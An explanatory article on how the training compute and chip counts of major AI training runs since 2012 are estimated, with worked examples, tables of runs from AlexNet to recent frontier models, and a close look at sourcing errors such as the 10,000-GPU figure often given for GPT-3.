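# Chip counts and computing power in frontier AI training runs since 2010

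## What is counted, and how training compute is estimated

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to produce one finished AI model. The size of a training run is usually measured by its training compute and its chip count, the number of specialised processors used. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that training compute grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2010 and 2024. Forecasters extrapolate from that trend, and some laws use training compute as a threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 1e25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that few developers report their training compute. Most available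 figures are outsiders' estimates, and their reliability depends on the estimation method.

### Operations, speed and chips

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn a text into a prediction of what comes next. In the first stage of training, pre-training, the network processes huge amounts of text split into tokens (words or parts of words), and after each batch the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. The main method used today in the second stage, post-training, is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. Training compute in the full sense covers both stages.

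Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the products. Most of the multiplications do not depend on one another's results, so a chip that performs thousands of them at once is much faster than an ordinary processor. Such chips are called accelerators, or AI chips. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

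A single addition or multiplication is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, operations per second, measures a speed. The two are easy to confuse because papers abbreviate them inconsistently. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from model training, uses "FLOPs" for an amount, while *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on pausing AI development, uses "FLOPS" for a speed. Older papers also use the petaflop-day, the work of a machine that runs at 1e15 FLOP/s for a day, or roughly 1e20 FLOP. Chips usually perform a multiplication and the following addition as one instruction, so some software counts the pair as one operation. Chip makers and Epoch AI count it as two, so an estimate that follows the other convention is half as large.

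### Two formulas

One way to estimate training compute is to count the operations that the model's design requires. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP. A backward pass then works out how to correct the parameters. For each layer of the network it computes how the error depends on that layer's parameters, and also how it depends on the layer's input, so that the calculation can carry on into the layer before. Each of these costs about as much as the forward pass did, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains. That adds four FLOP, for a total of six per parameter per token:

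training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula suits dense language models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network, so only their active parameters count. The formula also omits some of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in the text. The omitted amount grows with the length of the text but is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found a gap of about 6% between the simple formula (3.8e25 FLOP) and a detailed calculation (4.06e25). *Hugging Carbon* gives a range of 5 to 8 for the multiplier and uses 6 as its baseline. The formula fits reinforcement learning less well, because the model spends much of that stage generating text, which requires only forward passes.

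The other way starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × utilisation

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's datasheet, and no real run reaches it, because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips and some steps cannot begin until others finish. Utilisation is the share of the peak that the run achieves. Erben and colleagues give 20–60% as the usual range for language models, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the manual for its database, gives 30–50% for large distributed runs. Utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning, since generating text keeps the chips less busy. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15–35% for pre-training on the chips they studied, and no more than about 20% for reinforcement learning.

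Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because an outsider who uses the hardware formula normally has to guess the utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware formula for regulators, because a developer can take the utilisation from its logs, the formula works for any training technique, and the developer does not have to reveal the model's design. The recommendations differ mostly because different people are doing the estimating. Where both methods can be used, their estimates rarely differ by more than a factor of two. This is reassuring for models whose developers published the details, but it is little evidence about models whose developers did not.

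For those models, Epoch AI sometimes resorts to a third method, inferring training compute from benchmark scores by comparison with models whose compute it knows. This assumes that the developer gets about as much capability out of each operation as its competitors do. Epoch AI advises leaving such estimates out of any study of how compute relates to performance, since the argument would be circular.

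### One run, worked both ways

For a hypothetical dense model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, counting operations gives 6 × 1e11 × 1e13 = 6e24 FLOP.

Suppose the developer used 2,000 Nvidia H100s for 88 days, or 7.6 million seconds, and the run achieved 40% of the chips' peak speed. Each H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so 2,000 × 9.89e14 × 7.6e6 × 0.4 again gives about 6e24 FLOP. A single H100 would have needed about 480 years, which is the main reason for spreading a run over many chips. Another reason is memory, since the parameters alone fill 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a standard H100 holds 80.

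Now let an outsider estimate the same run with one input wrong.

| Outsider's mistake | Estimate (FLOP) | Ratio to the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion | 7.2e24 | 1.2 |
| Utilisation of 30% instead of 40% | 4.5e24 | 0.75 |
| 110 days instead of 88 | 7.5e24 | 1.25 |
| The chip's 8-bit peak speed instead of its 16-bit peak | 1.2e25 | 2 |
| All 5,000 chips in the cluster instead of the 2,000 in the run | 1.5e25 | 2.5 |

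Either of the last two mistakes would put the model's estimated compute above the AI Act's threshold. Mistaking a mixture-of-experts model for a dense one can cause an even larger error. If only 20 billion of the 100 billion parameters were active, applying the simple formula to all of them would overestimate training compute by a factor of five.

Both formulas are products, so a proportional error in one input causes the same proportional error in the result, and errors in several inputs multiply. Errors can also cancel. Someone who guessed 30% utilisation and 110 days would have both inputs wrong but still get within 7% of the true figure. If three inputs are each uncertain by a factor of 1.5, the result could be off by a factor of 3.4 at worst, and typically by a factor of about 2 if the errors are independent.

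Epoch AI grades its estimates by how uncertain they are. The 90% interval is a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and about 31 for "speculative" ones. Developers can make much more accurate estimates from their own records. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose models, accepts either formula and expects an estimate to be accurate to within 30%.

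### Chip generations and number formats

A chip count means little without the type of chip. In 16-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s, the later A100 about 300 trillion, and the H100 989 trillion. This means 8,000 V100s have roughly the same peak speed as 1,000 H100s, and a newer run can use fewer chips than an older one but several times as much compute.

H100-equivalents put different chips on one scale. Epoch AI (2026) divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. For chips that lack an 8-bit mode, it uses the 16-bit speed. One Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Like all measures based on peak speed, the scale doesn't account for differences in how much of that speed chips reach in practice. Nvidia's H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 and therefore counts as one H100-equivalent,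 but its memory and its links to other chips are slower, so Denain and Wu assumed a lower utilisation.

The number format is the number of binary digits that the chip uses to store each value. Shorter numbers are less precise and can make training unstable, but the chip processes them faster. Erben and colleagues put the speedup from 16-bit to 8-bit at about twofold, while Denain and Wu, for a model trained in 8-bit, used a peak speed only about 1.5 times their 16-bit figure. For older models the format is often unknown. One group trained a medical model called MedBERT for a week on a single V100 but did not report the format or whether it used the chip's fast matrix units. Epoch AI estimates that these omissions alone leave the compute uncertain by a factor of four.

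The usual convention, which Epoch AI and the European Commission both follow, counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. The number format therefore affects how long a run takes but not its training compute. Had the invented developer trained in 8-bit at twice the peak speed and the same utilisation, the 2,000 chips would have finished in 44 days, and the training compute would still have been 6e24 FLOP. An outsider who knew the run took 44 days but assumed 16-bit would have reported 3e24 FLOP. Long-run trends in training compute thus combine operations of quite different precision, and part of the growth in recent runs may reflect the use of lower-precision arithmetic.

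### Chips in the run, in the cluster, in the company

A run's chip count includes only the accelerators used to train that one model. The cluster, the set of accelerators networked closely enough to train a model together, may be larger, since a developer can divide it between several jobs. News reports tend to give the size of the cluster, and using that number in the hardware formula can overstate the run's training compute.

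The number of chips a company owns also differs from the number it uses. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but its research arm, Google DeepMind, probably used less than half of them, because cloud customers and Google's other products used the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.2 million. That total includes chips used for research and for running finished models for customers, so it doesn't show how many chips a particular training run used.

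The total compute used to develop a model exceeds its training compute, often by a wide margin. Before the final run, developers test ideas at smaller scale, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimated the share of research and development spending on compute that went to the final runs of released models. Their estimates were 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, also Chinese. The sample is small, and the figures are shares of spending rather than of operations. Because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, the final runs' share of operations was probably higher.

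Compute for the final training run and total development compute can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that GPT-5's final run used less compute but its development probably used more in total, because OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

The EU's legal definition falls between the two. For models that may pose systemic risk, the Commission's guidelines include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer discards. They exclude exploratory experiments, safety evaluations and the training of any larger model from which the developer distilled the new one.

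### Converting growth rates

Researchers state exponential growth as a yearly growth factor, a doubling time, or the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) gained per year. A quantity that grows by a factor g each year doubles every 12 × log 2 / log g months and gains log₁₀ g orders of magnitude a year.

| Growth factor per year | Doubling time (months) | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
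| 3.1 | 7.4 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 0.70 |
| 11.5 | 3.4 | 1.06 |

A difference of a few months in doubling time can mean a large difference in growth. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* found that training compute doubled about every 6 months, while an earlier OpenAI analysis found a doubling time of 3.4 months. Compute grows fourfold a year at the first rate and more than elevenfold at the second, so after five years the two projections differ by a factor of about 200. Work on costs more often uses orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found that the cost of final training runs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, which is roughly a tripling.

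Logarithms also let us divide growth among its causes. Training compute is the product of chip count, speed per chip, duration and utilisation, so its yearly growth factor is the product of their growth factors, and the logarithms of those factors add up. If in one year the chip count doubles, chips become 1.5 times as fast, runs last a third longer and utilisation stays the same, training compute grows fourfold. The extra chips then account for log 2 / log 4, or half, of the growth.

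## Chip counts from 2012 to 2021, and the runs around 2020

Working out how much of the growth in training compute came from extra chips requires chip counts for both the start and end of the period. The year 2020 is a natural starting point because developers still published a good deal about their largest runs. For most well-known runs between 2019 and 2021, they gave the number of chips or enough detail to infer it. The main exception is GPT-3, the language model OpenAI presented in May 2020. The figure usually given, 10,000 chips, is the number in an entire supercomputer, but OpenAI wrote only that it had used part of a cluster.

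### From two chips to several hundred

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained the image classifier AlexNet on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards in five to six days. They needed two cards because the network did not fit into the three gigabytes of memory on one. AlexNet set off the modern growth of neural networks. By 2016 Google was using 96 Nvidia K80 GPUs to train GNMT, its neural translation system, for a single pair of languages, which took about six days. In 2018 Google trained the larger version of BERT, a model for analysing text, on 64 TPU chips in four days.

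Chips are harder to count for programs that learn by playing games, because some chips train the network while others play the games it learns from. DeepMind used 64 GPUs to train the network for AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 Go program, but did not say how many other chips played the games. For the successor, AlphaZero, it reported that 5,000 first-generation TPUs did so. If those chips count, AlphaZero reached the thousands three years before GPT-3. But Google had built them to run finished networks, and chips that play separate games hardly need to exchange data, so scaling up this work was much easier than training one large network on 5,000 chips. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, relied heavily on ordinary processors. The Register (2020) reported 256 Nvidia P100 GPUs and more than 128,000 processor cores.

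Language models reached several hundred chips in 2019. GPT-2 used 256 TPUv3 cores, according to The Register, or 128 chips with two cores each. *Megatron-LM* (2019), a paper by Nvidia researchers, describes training a model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 GPUs. A single GPU reached 39 trillion operations per second (39 teraFLOP/s), or 30% of its peak. With 512 working together, the average per GPU fell to about 29.5 teraFLOP/s because the chips spent part of their time exchanging data. Each pass through the training text took about two days, and the run made a little over four passes, so it lasted roughly nine days.

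### The runs of 2019 to 2021

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) has the best figures for the next group of runs. Most of its authors worked at Google and could take chip counts and running times from the company's records. An earlier reconstruction by outsiders had overestimated the emissions of one Google project 88-fold, partly because the researchers assumed that Google had tested full-size models when it had tested small ones.

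In the table below, D marks a figure that the developer disclosed or calculated from its own measurements, and I marks one inferred from other published figures. "Not given" means the developer's account of the run does not include the figure.

| Model (developer, parameters) | Trained | Chip | Chip count | Days | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (University of Toronto) | 2012 | GTX 580 | 2 (D) | 5–6 (D) | not given |
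| GNMT (Google) | 2016 | K80 | 96 (D) | 6 (D) | not given |
| AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind) | 2017 | GPU, type not given | 64 for learning (D); unknown for play | 40 (D) | not given |
| BERT-Large (Google, 0.34 billion) | 2018 | TPU | 64 (D) | 4 (D) | not given |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 1.5 billion) | 2019 | TPUv3 | 128 (I) | not given | not given |
| Megatron-LM (Nvidia, 8.3 billion) | 2019 | V100 | 512 (D) | 9 (I) | about 1e22 (I) |
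| T5 (Google, 11 billion) | Sep 2019 | TPUv3 | 512 (D) | 20 (D) | 4.05e22 (D) |
| Meena (Google, 2.6 billion) | Dec 2019 | TPUv3 | 1,024 (D) | 30 (D) | 1.12e23 (D) |
| Turing-NLG (Microsoft, 17 billion) | by early 2020 | V100 | 256 (D) | not given | not given |
| GShard (Google, 600 billion) | Apr 2020 | TPUv3 | 1,024 (D) | 3.1 (D) | 1.33e22 (D) |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 175 billion) | by May 2020 | V100 | unknown; at most 10,000 (I) | unknown; at least 15 (I) | 3.14e23 (D) |
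| Switch Transformer (Google, 1,500 billion) | Oct 2020 | TPUv3 | 1,024 (D) | 27 (D) | 8.22e22 (D) |
| Gopher (DeepMind, 280 billion) | Nov–Dec 2020 | TPUv3 | 4,096 (D) | 38 (D) | 6.31e23, with recomputation (D) |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia, 530 billion) | 2021 | A100 | 2,240–3,360 (I) | 35–48 (I) | 8.6e23 (I) |

For T5, Meena, GShard and Switch Transformer, Patterson and colleagues knew the number of chips and the running time, measured the speed, and multiplied the three to get the training compute. The chips ran at 28–39% of their peak speed. The compute for Meena, a chatbot, can also be estimated from its parameter and token counts. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) reports 164 passes through the training text, or about 10 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, this gives 1.6e23 FLOP, about 40% more than Patterson and colleagues' figure,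 which is an ordinary difference between these two methods.

Parameter counts are a poor guide to chip counts in this group. GShard, a translation model, had more than 200 times as many parameters as Meena, but Google trained it on the same number of chips in a tenth of the time. GShard was a mixture of experts that used only 0.25% of its parameters for each token.

The training compute reported for Gopher in DeepMind's paper *Scaling Language Models* (2021) includes recomputation, so it needs adjusting before it is compared with the other totals. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing all of them takes a great deal of memory. Developers therefore often discard most of them and compute them again, which adds roughly one extra forward pass. The paper puts the increase at 33%. Without it, Gopher's training compute comes to about 4.7e23 FLOP, or 1.5 times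 GPT-3's. DeepMind called its figure a lower bound because it left out work lost to interruptions.

The chip count for Megatron-Turing NLG is an inference. According to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), the developers used Selene, an Nvidia supercomputer with 4,480 A100s, and measured training speed on 2,240, 2,800 and 3,360 of them. They trained the model on 270 billion tokens in batches of about 3.9 million, which takes about 69,000 steps. The run would have lasted 48 days on 2,240 chips, at 60.1 seconds a step, or 35 days on 3,360 chips, at 44.4 seconds a step. Using 50% more chips therefore made training only 35% faster. This is common when chips are added but the batch size stays the same, because each chip does less work between exchanges of data.

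### Cores, whole systems and speed tests

Some sources misstate several of these counts, most often by confusing TPU chips with TPU cores. Google's researchers often reported cores, since their software treated each core as a separate device. The Meena paper gives 2,048 TPUv3 cores, and *GShard* (2020) gives the same number for its translation model. Patterson and colleagues list 1,024 chips for each. (They also list 3.1 days of training for GShard, where its own paper gives 4.0, and do not explain the difference.) *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022), a long survey, says that Google trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on "2048 TPU". This is almost certainly Switch Transformer, with its 1,024 chips counted by core. BERT's paper uses a third unit, the "Cloud TPU", a board with four chips, so its 16 Cloud TPUs are 64 chips, or 128 cores.

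An error of a factor of two is as large as a year's growth in a quantity that doubles annually, and some errors are larger. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (2022), which lists the hardware behind dozens of language models, gives 4,096 V100s for Turing-NLG. Nvidia's *Microsoft Trains Turing-NLG, World's Largest Transformer Language Model*, a post from the day of the release, gives 16 servers with 16 V100s each, or 256. The 2022 figure is 16 times too high, perhaps because someone multiplied by the number of chips per server twice.

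The same list gives about 8,000 A100s for Megatron-Turing NLG, more than Selene contained in total. The *Roadmap* survey describes all 4,480 of Selene's chips as running at over 113 teraFLOP/s each, but the developers measured that speed on 3,360 chips.

Both surveys also include an entry for 3,072 A100s and a trillion parameters, taken from *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021). Narayanan and colleagues ran a model of that size long enough to measure its speed, and estimated that training it fully would take 84 days. The entry shows how many chips their software could coordinate, so it does not belong in a series of training runs.

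### Where GPT-3's 10,000 chips come from

OpenAI put GPT-3's training compute at 3.14e23 FLOP. The simple formula gives nearly the same figure, 3.15e23, for a model with 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI's paper on the model, says OpenAI trained all versions of GPT-3 on V100s "on part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft". In February 2021 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Patterson and colleagues that each V100 had run GPT-3 at 24.6 teraFLOP/s. That is about 20% of the chip's peak of 125 teraFLOP/s, a little below what Nvidia had reached on 512 GPUs with Megatron-LM.

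Dividing the total computation by the speed per chip gives 1.28e10 chip-seconds, or about 148,000 chip-days. This figure is fairly reliable, but many combinations of chip count and training days would produce it.

Patterson and colleagues needed one combination of GPU count and training time for their table. Their appendix explains that they took the count, 10,000 GPUs, from an Nvidia press release and calculated the duration of 14.8 days from it, rather than measuring it. They were estimating energy use, and they pointed out that two weeks on 10,000 GPUs and 20 weeks on 1,000 would use the same amount of energy.

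The table lists GPT-3's chips and days in the same rows as Google's recorded ones, so it is easy to miss that Patterson and colleagues calculated GPT-3's 14.8 days. They used a speed of about 25 teraFLOP/s per chip, or 20% of peak. Dividing 3.14e23 FLOP by 10,000 chips and 14.8 days gives that speed again, so the realistic result doesn't confirm the chip count or the duration. Dividing by 2,000 chips and 74 days would give the same speed.

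The press release is probably Nvidia's *OpenAI Presents GPT-3, a 175 Billion Parameters Language Model*. It quotes OpenAI's sentence about using part of a cluster. Two paragraphs later, it reports that Microsoft and OpenAI had announced a new 10,000-GPU supercomputer that month, but Nvidia did not write that GPT-3 had used all the GPUs. The number comes from Microsoft's May 2020 announcement, which described "a single system with more than 285,000 CPU cores, 10,000 GPUs" and did not mention GPT-3.

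*Microsoft supercomputers*, a web page that collects the company's public statements, quotes two Microsoft executives, Kevin Scott and Mark Russinovich, who both said in 2024 that this system had trained GPT-3. Neither said how much of the system the run used. OpenAI said it used "part of" a cluster, so the system's 10,000 chips are an upper limit for the run.

Later authors dropped the qualification. Narayanan and colleagues wrote in passing, without a source, that "roughly 10,000 GPUs were used" to train GPT-3. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy, assumed that the run used all 10,000 chips when calculating its training time, and cited OpenAI's paper for the hardware. At the assumed speed of 28 teraFLOP/s per chip, the run would have taken about 13 days. Neither paper adds evidence beyond the size of the cluster. The *Parameter Gap* list more cautiously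 left GPT-3's chip count blank.

### How many chips GPT-3 could have used

The 148,000 chip-days still rule some numbers out.

| V100s in the run | Days needed at 24.6 teraFLOP/s per chip |
|---|---|
| 400 | 369 |
| 1,000 | 148 |
| 2,000 | 74 |
| 5,000 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 14.8 |

The training text included web pages collected in 2019, and the paper appeared in May 2020. A run of a year or more would hardly fit between the two, especially as OpenAI also had to run dozens of tests and write up the results, so a few hundred chips seem too few. A run of several months is harder to exclude. Scott dated the supercomputer to 2020 and Russinovich to 2019. If Russinovich is right, OpenAI could have had it for some months before Microsoft announced it. Around 1,000 chips is a reasonable lower limit, though less certain than the upper limit of 10,000.

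The evidence doesn't favour any particular number within that range. OpenAI had reasons to use a large share of the machine, since Microsoft had built it for this sort of work and using more chips would finish the run sooner. But OpenAI also had other uses for the chips, including training seven smaller versions of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens each. Together, those seven took about 14% as much computation as the largest version.

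Engineering limits don't settle the matter either, because OpenAI could feasibly have trained GPT-3 on the whole 10,000-chip machine or on a tenth of it. The simplest way to spread training over many chips is data parallelism, in which each chip holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. Narayanan and colleagues noted that GPT-3's batch of 1,536 text sequences could occupy at most 1,536 chips in this way. But GPT-3 was far too large for one chip's memory, so OpenAI also had to split each copy over many chips. In one of Narayanan and colleagues' tests, a copy of a model this size took up 96 GPUs. At 96 GPUs per copy, 10,000 chips would hold about 104 copies, each processing about 15 sequences of the batch.

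Estimates of chip counts that assume peak speed are too low. In July 2020, before OpenAI's measured speed was public, *Carbontracker* (2020), which presents a tool for estimating the emissions of training, converted GPT-3's total training computation into about 310 GPUs running for 90 days. It assumed 130 teraFLOP/s, the peak of the fastest V100. At the speed Sutskever reported, a 90-day run would have needed about 1,640 GPUs.

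The number of chip-days is itself uncertain, because OpenAI's published total leaves out recomputation and Sutskever's figure may include it. If it does, the run took a third more chip-days than the table assumes, and would have taken nearly 20 days even on all 10,000 chips.

### The same model on newer chips

Narayanan and colleagues also estimated how long GPT-3 would take on the A100, the V100's successor. On 1,024 A100s their software reached 140 teraFLOP/s per chip, and from this they calculated 34 days. They did not train the model. They measured the speed and applied a formula with eight operations per parameter per token in place of six, to allow for recomputation:

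8 × 3e11 tokens × 1.75e11 parameters / (1,024 × 1.4e14 FLOP/s) ≈ 2.9 million seconds

Training for 34 days on 1,024 A100s is compatible with Patterson and colleagues' figure of 15 days on 10,000 V100s. The totals are about 35,000 and 148,000 chip-days, a ratio of 4.2. The A100's peak speed is 2.5 times the V100's, and higher utilisation accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.7. Excluding recomputed operations, the A100s ran at about 105 teraFLOP/s, or 34% of their peak, against 20% for OpenAI's V100s. With only 1,024 V100s running at the same speed, OpenAI would have needed 144 days.

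The estimate is sometimes useful as a rule of thumb for what a model of GPT-3's size required in 2021, but it is not evidence of what OpenAI did in 2020. A model's size only loosely determines the number of chips used to train it. In the same paper, Narayanan and colleagues gave training times for a GPT-3-sized model of 84 days on 384 A100s, 43 days on 768 and 23 days on 1,536. The total rises only from about 32,000 to 35,000 chip-days across that range, so within wide limits a developer can choose the number of chips based on how many it has and how long it is willing to wait.

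### The 2020 baseline

Apart from GPT-3, the documented language-model runs of 2019 to 2021 used between about a hundred and a few thousand chips. Google usually used 1,024, the number in a TPUv3 pod, which it networked together as one machine. Gopher used 4,096 chips, as many as four pods hold. Developers elsewhere worked at a similar scale. The *Parameter Gap* list, which is more credible for these models than for Microsoft's, gives 1,024 A100s for HyperCLOVA, from the Korean company Naver, 2,128 GPUs for Yuan 1.0, from the Chinese company Inspur, and 384 V100s for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0.

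If GPT-3 was trained on 10,000 chips, it used far more than the other runs around 2020. Its count would be about ten times that of Meena, which Google had trained only a few months earlier, though its training compute was only 2.8 times Meena's. For both figures to be right, GPT-3's run must have lasted half as long as Meena's, with its chips working at 58% of the speed of Meena's. The speed is on record, but the short duration is inferred from the assumed chip count. If OpenAI used 2,000 or 3,000 chips, GPT-3's chip count was fairly ordinary, even though its training compute was unusually large.

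If a developer trained a model on 100,000 chips in 2025, a round number chosen for illustration, the growth rate since 2020 would depend a good deal on which run is used as the starting point.

| Baseline in 2020 | Chips | Growth by 2025 | Growth factor per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, if it used the whole system | 10,000 | 10x | 1.6 | 18 |
| Gopher | 4,096 | 24x | 1.9 | 13 |
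| GPT-3, if it used a fifth of the system | 2,000 | 50x | 2.2 | 11 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,024 | 98x | 2.5 | 9 |
| Turing-NLG | 256 | 391x | 3.3 | 7 |

Even when every source is quoted accurately, chip counts seem to have exploded if the comparison starts from Turing-NLG, but to have grown modestly if it starts from GPT-3, at 10,000 chips. A fair comparison uses the same kind of run at both ends, so a 2025 run chosen because it was among the largest should be compared with one of the largest runs of 2020. That excludes Turing-NLG, and probably Switch Transformer, which used about a quarter of GPT-3's training compute.

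Gopher is the better baseline of the remaining two. DeepMind disclosed its chip count and duration, and trained it in the last two months of 2020 with more compute than OpenAI had used for GPT-3. A TPUv3 has almost the same peak speed as a V100 (123 and 125 teraFLOP/s), so the two chip counts are directly comparable. Gopher is easy to overlook because DeepMind did not publish the paper until December 2021. A dataset that dates models by publication will place it in 2021, which leaves GPT-3 as the largest run of 2020 and moves the apparent start of the trend by a year.

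The choice also affects the explanation of the growth. GPT-3's training compute is fixed at 3.14e23 FLOP and the speed of its chips at 24.6 teraFLOP/s, so a higher chip count means a shorter run. If GPT-3 trained for 15 days on 10,000 chips, a later run of 90 days lasted six times as long, and the longer duration appears to explain much of the growth. If GPT-3 trained for 74 days on 2,000 chips, duration explains almost none of the growth, and that part is attributed to extra chips instead. The contribution of chips differs by a factor of five between the two cases, and both are consistent with everything OpenAI has disclosed about the run.

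For 2020, the training compute of the largest known runs is much better established than the number of chips they used. OpenAI published GPT-3's total, which matches the figure calculated from the model's size and token count to within 1%. DeepMind published Gopher's total and the share of it that was recomputation.

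## Training runs since 2022: what developers disclosed and what outsiders estimated

From 2022, the leading developers published less and less about their largest runs. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware and training compute, and Google did much the same with PaLM 2 two months later. Developers that release their models' weights, such as Meta and DeepSeek, still document their runs. For the others, nearly every figure comes from a press report or an outsider's estimate. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed an upper limit for most of its recent models, which was lower than outsiders had assumed.

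The table uses D and I as before, for disclosed and inferred figures, and adds P for press reports of leaked data.

| Model (developer) | Released | Chips | Days | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (Google) | Apr 2022 | 6,144 TPUv4s (D) | 64, the shorter part on half the chips (D) | 2.5e24 (D) |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Mar 2023 | about 25,000 A100s (P) | 90–100 (P) | about 2e25 (I) |
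| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Jul 2024 | up to about 16,000 H100s (D) | about 78 (I) | 3.8e25 (D) |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | Dec 2024 | 2,048 H800s (D) | about 54 (I) | 3.3e24 (I) |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Feb 2025 | unknown; more than one cluster (D) | unknown | more than 1e26 (I) |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | Feb 2025 | unknown; in the Colossus cluster (D) | unknown | unknown |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Jul 2025 | unknown; in the Colossus cluster (D) | unknown | about 5e26 (I) |
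| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Aug 2025 | unknown | unknown | about 5e25 (I) |
| Most Claude models of 2026 (Anthropic) | 2026 | unknown | unknown | under 1e26 (D) |

### Three documented runs

PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, was the last of Google's largest models to come with a full account of its training. Google trained it on 780 billion tokens, which took 2.5e24 FLOP, eight times GPT-3's total. The run used 6,144 TPUv4 chips, 50% more chips than Gopher's. Google reported a utilisation of 46% and a running time of 1,200 hours on all the chips plus 336 hours on half of them. Each chip has a peak speed of 275 trillion FLOP/s, so the chips could have carried out 8.3e24 FLOP in that time, and the useful work was only 30% of this. Google explained that the hours include downtime and repeated steps, while the 46% covers only periods when training was going well. An outsider who combined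 the published utilisation with the full running time would have overestimated PaLM's compute by 50%.

The gap between reported and average utilisation was smaller for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained this dense model on 15.6 trillion tokens and reported a utilisation of 38–43%. It also reported 30.84 million GPU-hours, equivalent to about 78 days on 16,384 H100s. The model's size, token count and GPU-hours give an average utilisation of 35%. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in one 54-day period, mostly from faulty hardware.

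DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, half as many chips as DeepMind had used for Gopher four years earlier. Pre-training took 2.66 million GPU-hours. Each chip averaged about 340 teraFLOP/s, which is 35% of its 16-bit peak and 17% of its peak in 8-bit, the precision DeepSeek used for most of the multiplications. Post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, or 0.2% of the total. DeepSeek put the cost of the run at $5.6 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour, and noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments.

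DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of Llama 3.1's training compute and scored higher on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report. By 2024, therefore, an outsider who assumed that models with similar performance took similar amounts of compute could be wrong by a factor of ten.

### GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and the Grok models

The usual figures for GPT-4 come from leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites these data, according to which OpenAI used around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At 30–50% utilisation, this comes to between 1.7e25 and 3.2e25 FLOP, and most authors estimate about 2e25.

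In a recorded discussion of GPT-4.5, OpenAI staff mentioned a convention that each whole number in the GPT series stands for a hundredfold increase. This provides a rough check on the leaked figures, which put GPT-4 at 56 to 103 times GPT-3's training compute. A hundredfold increase is within that range, but near the top.

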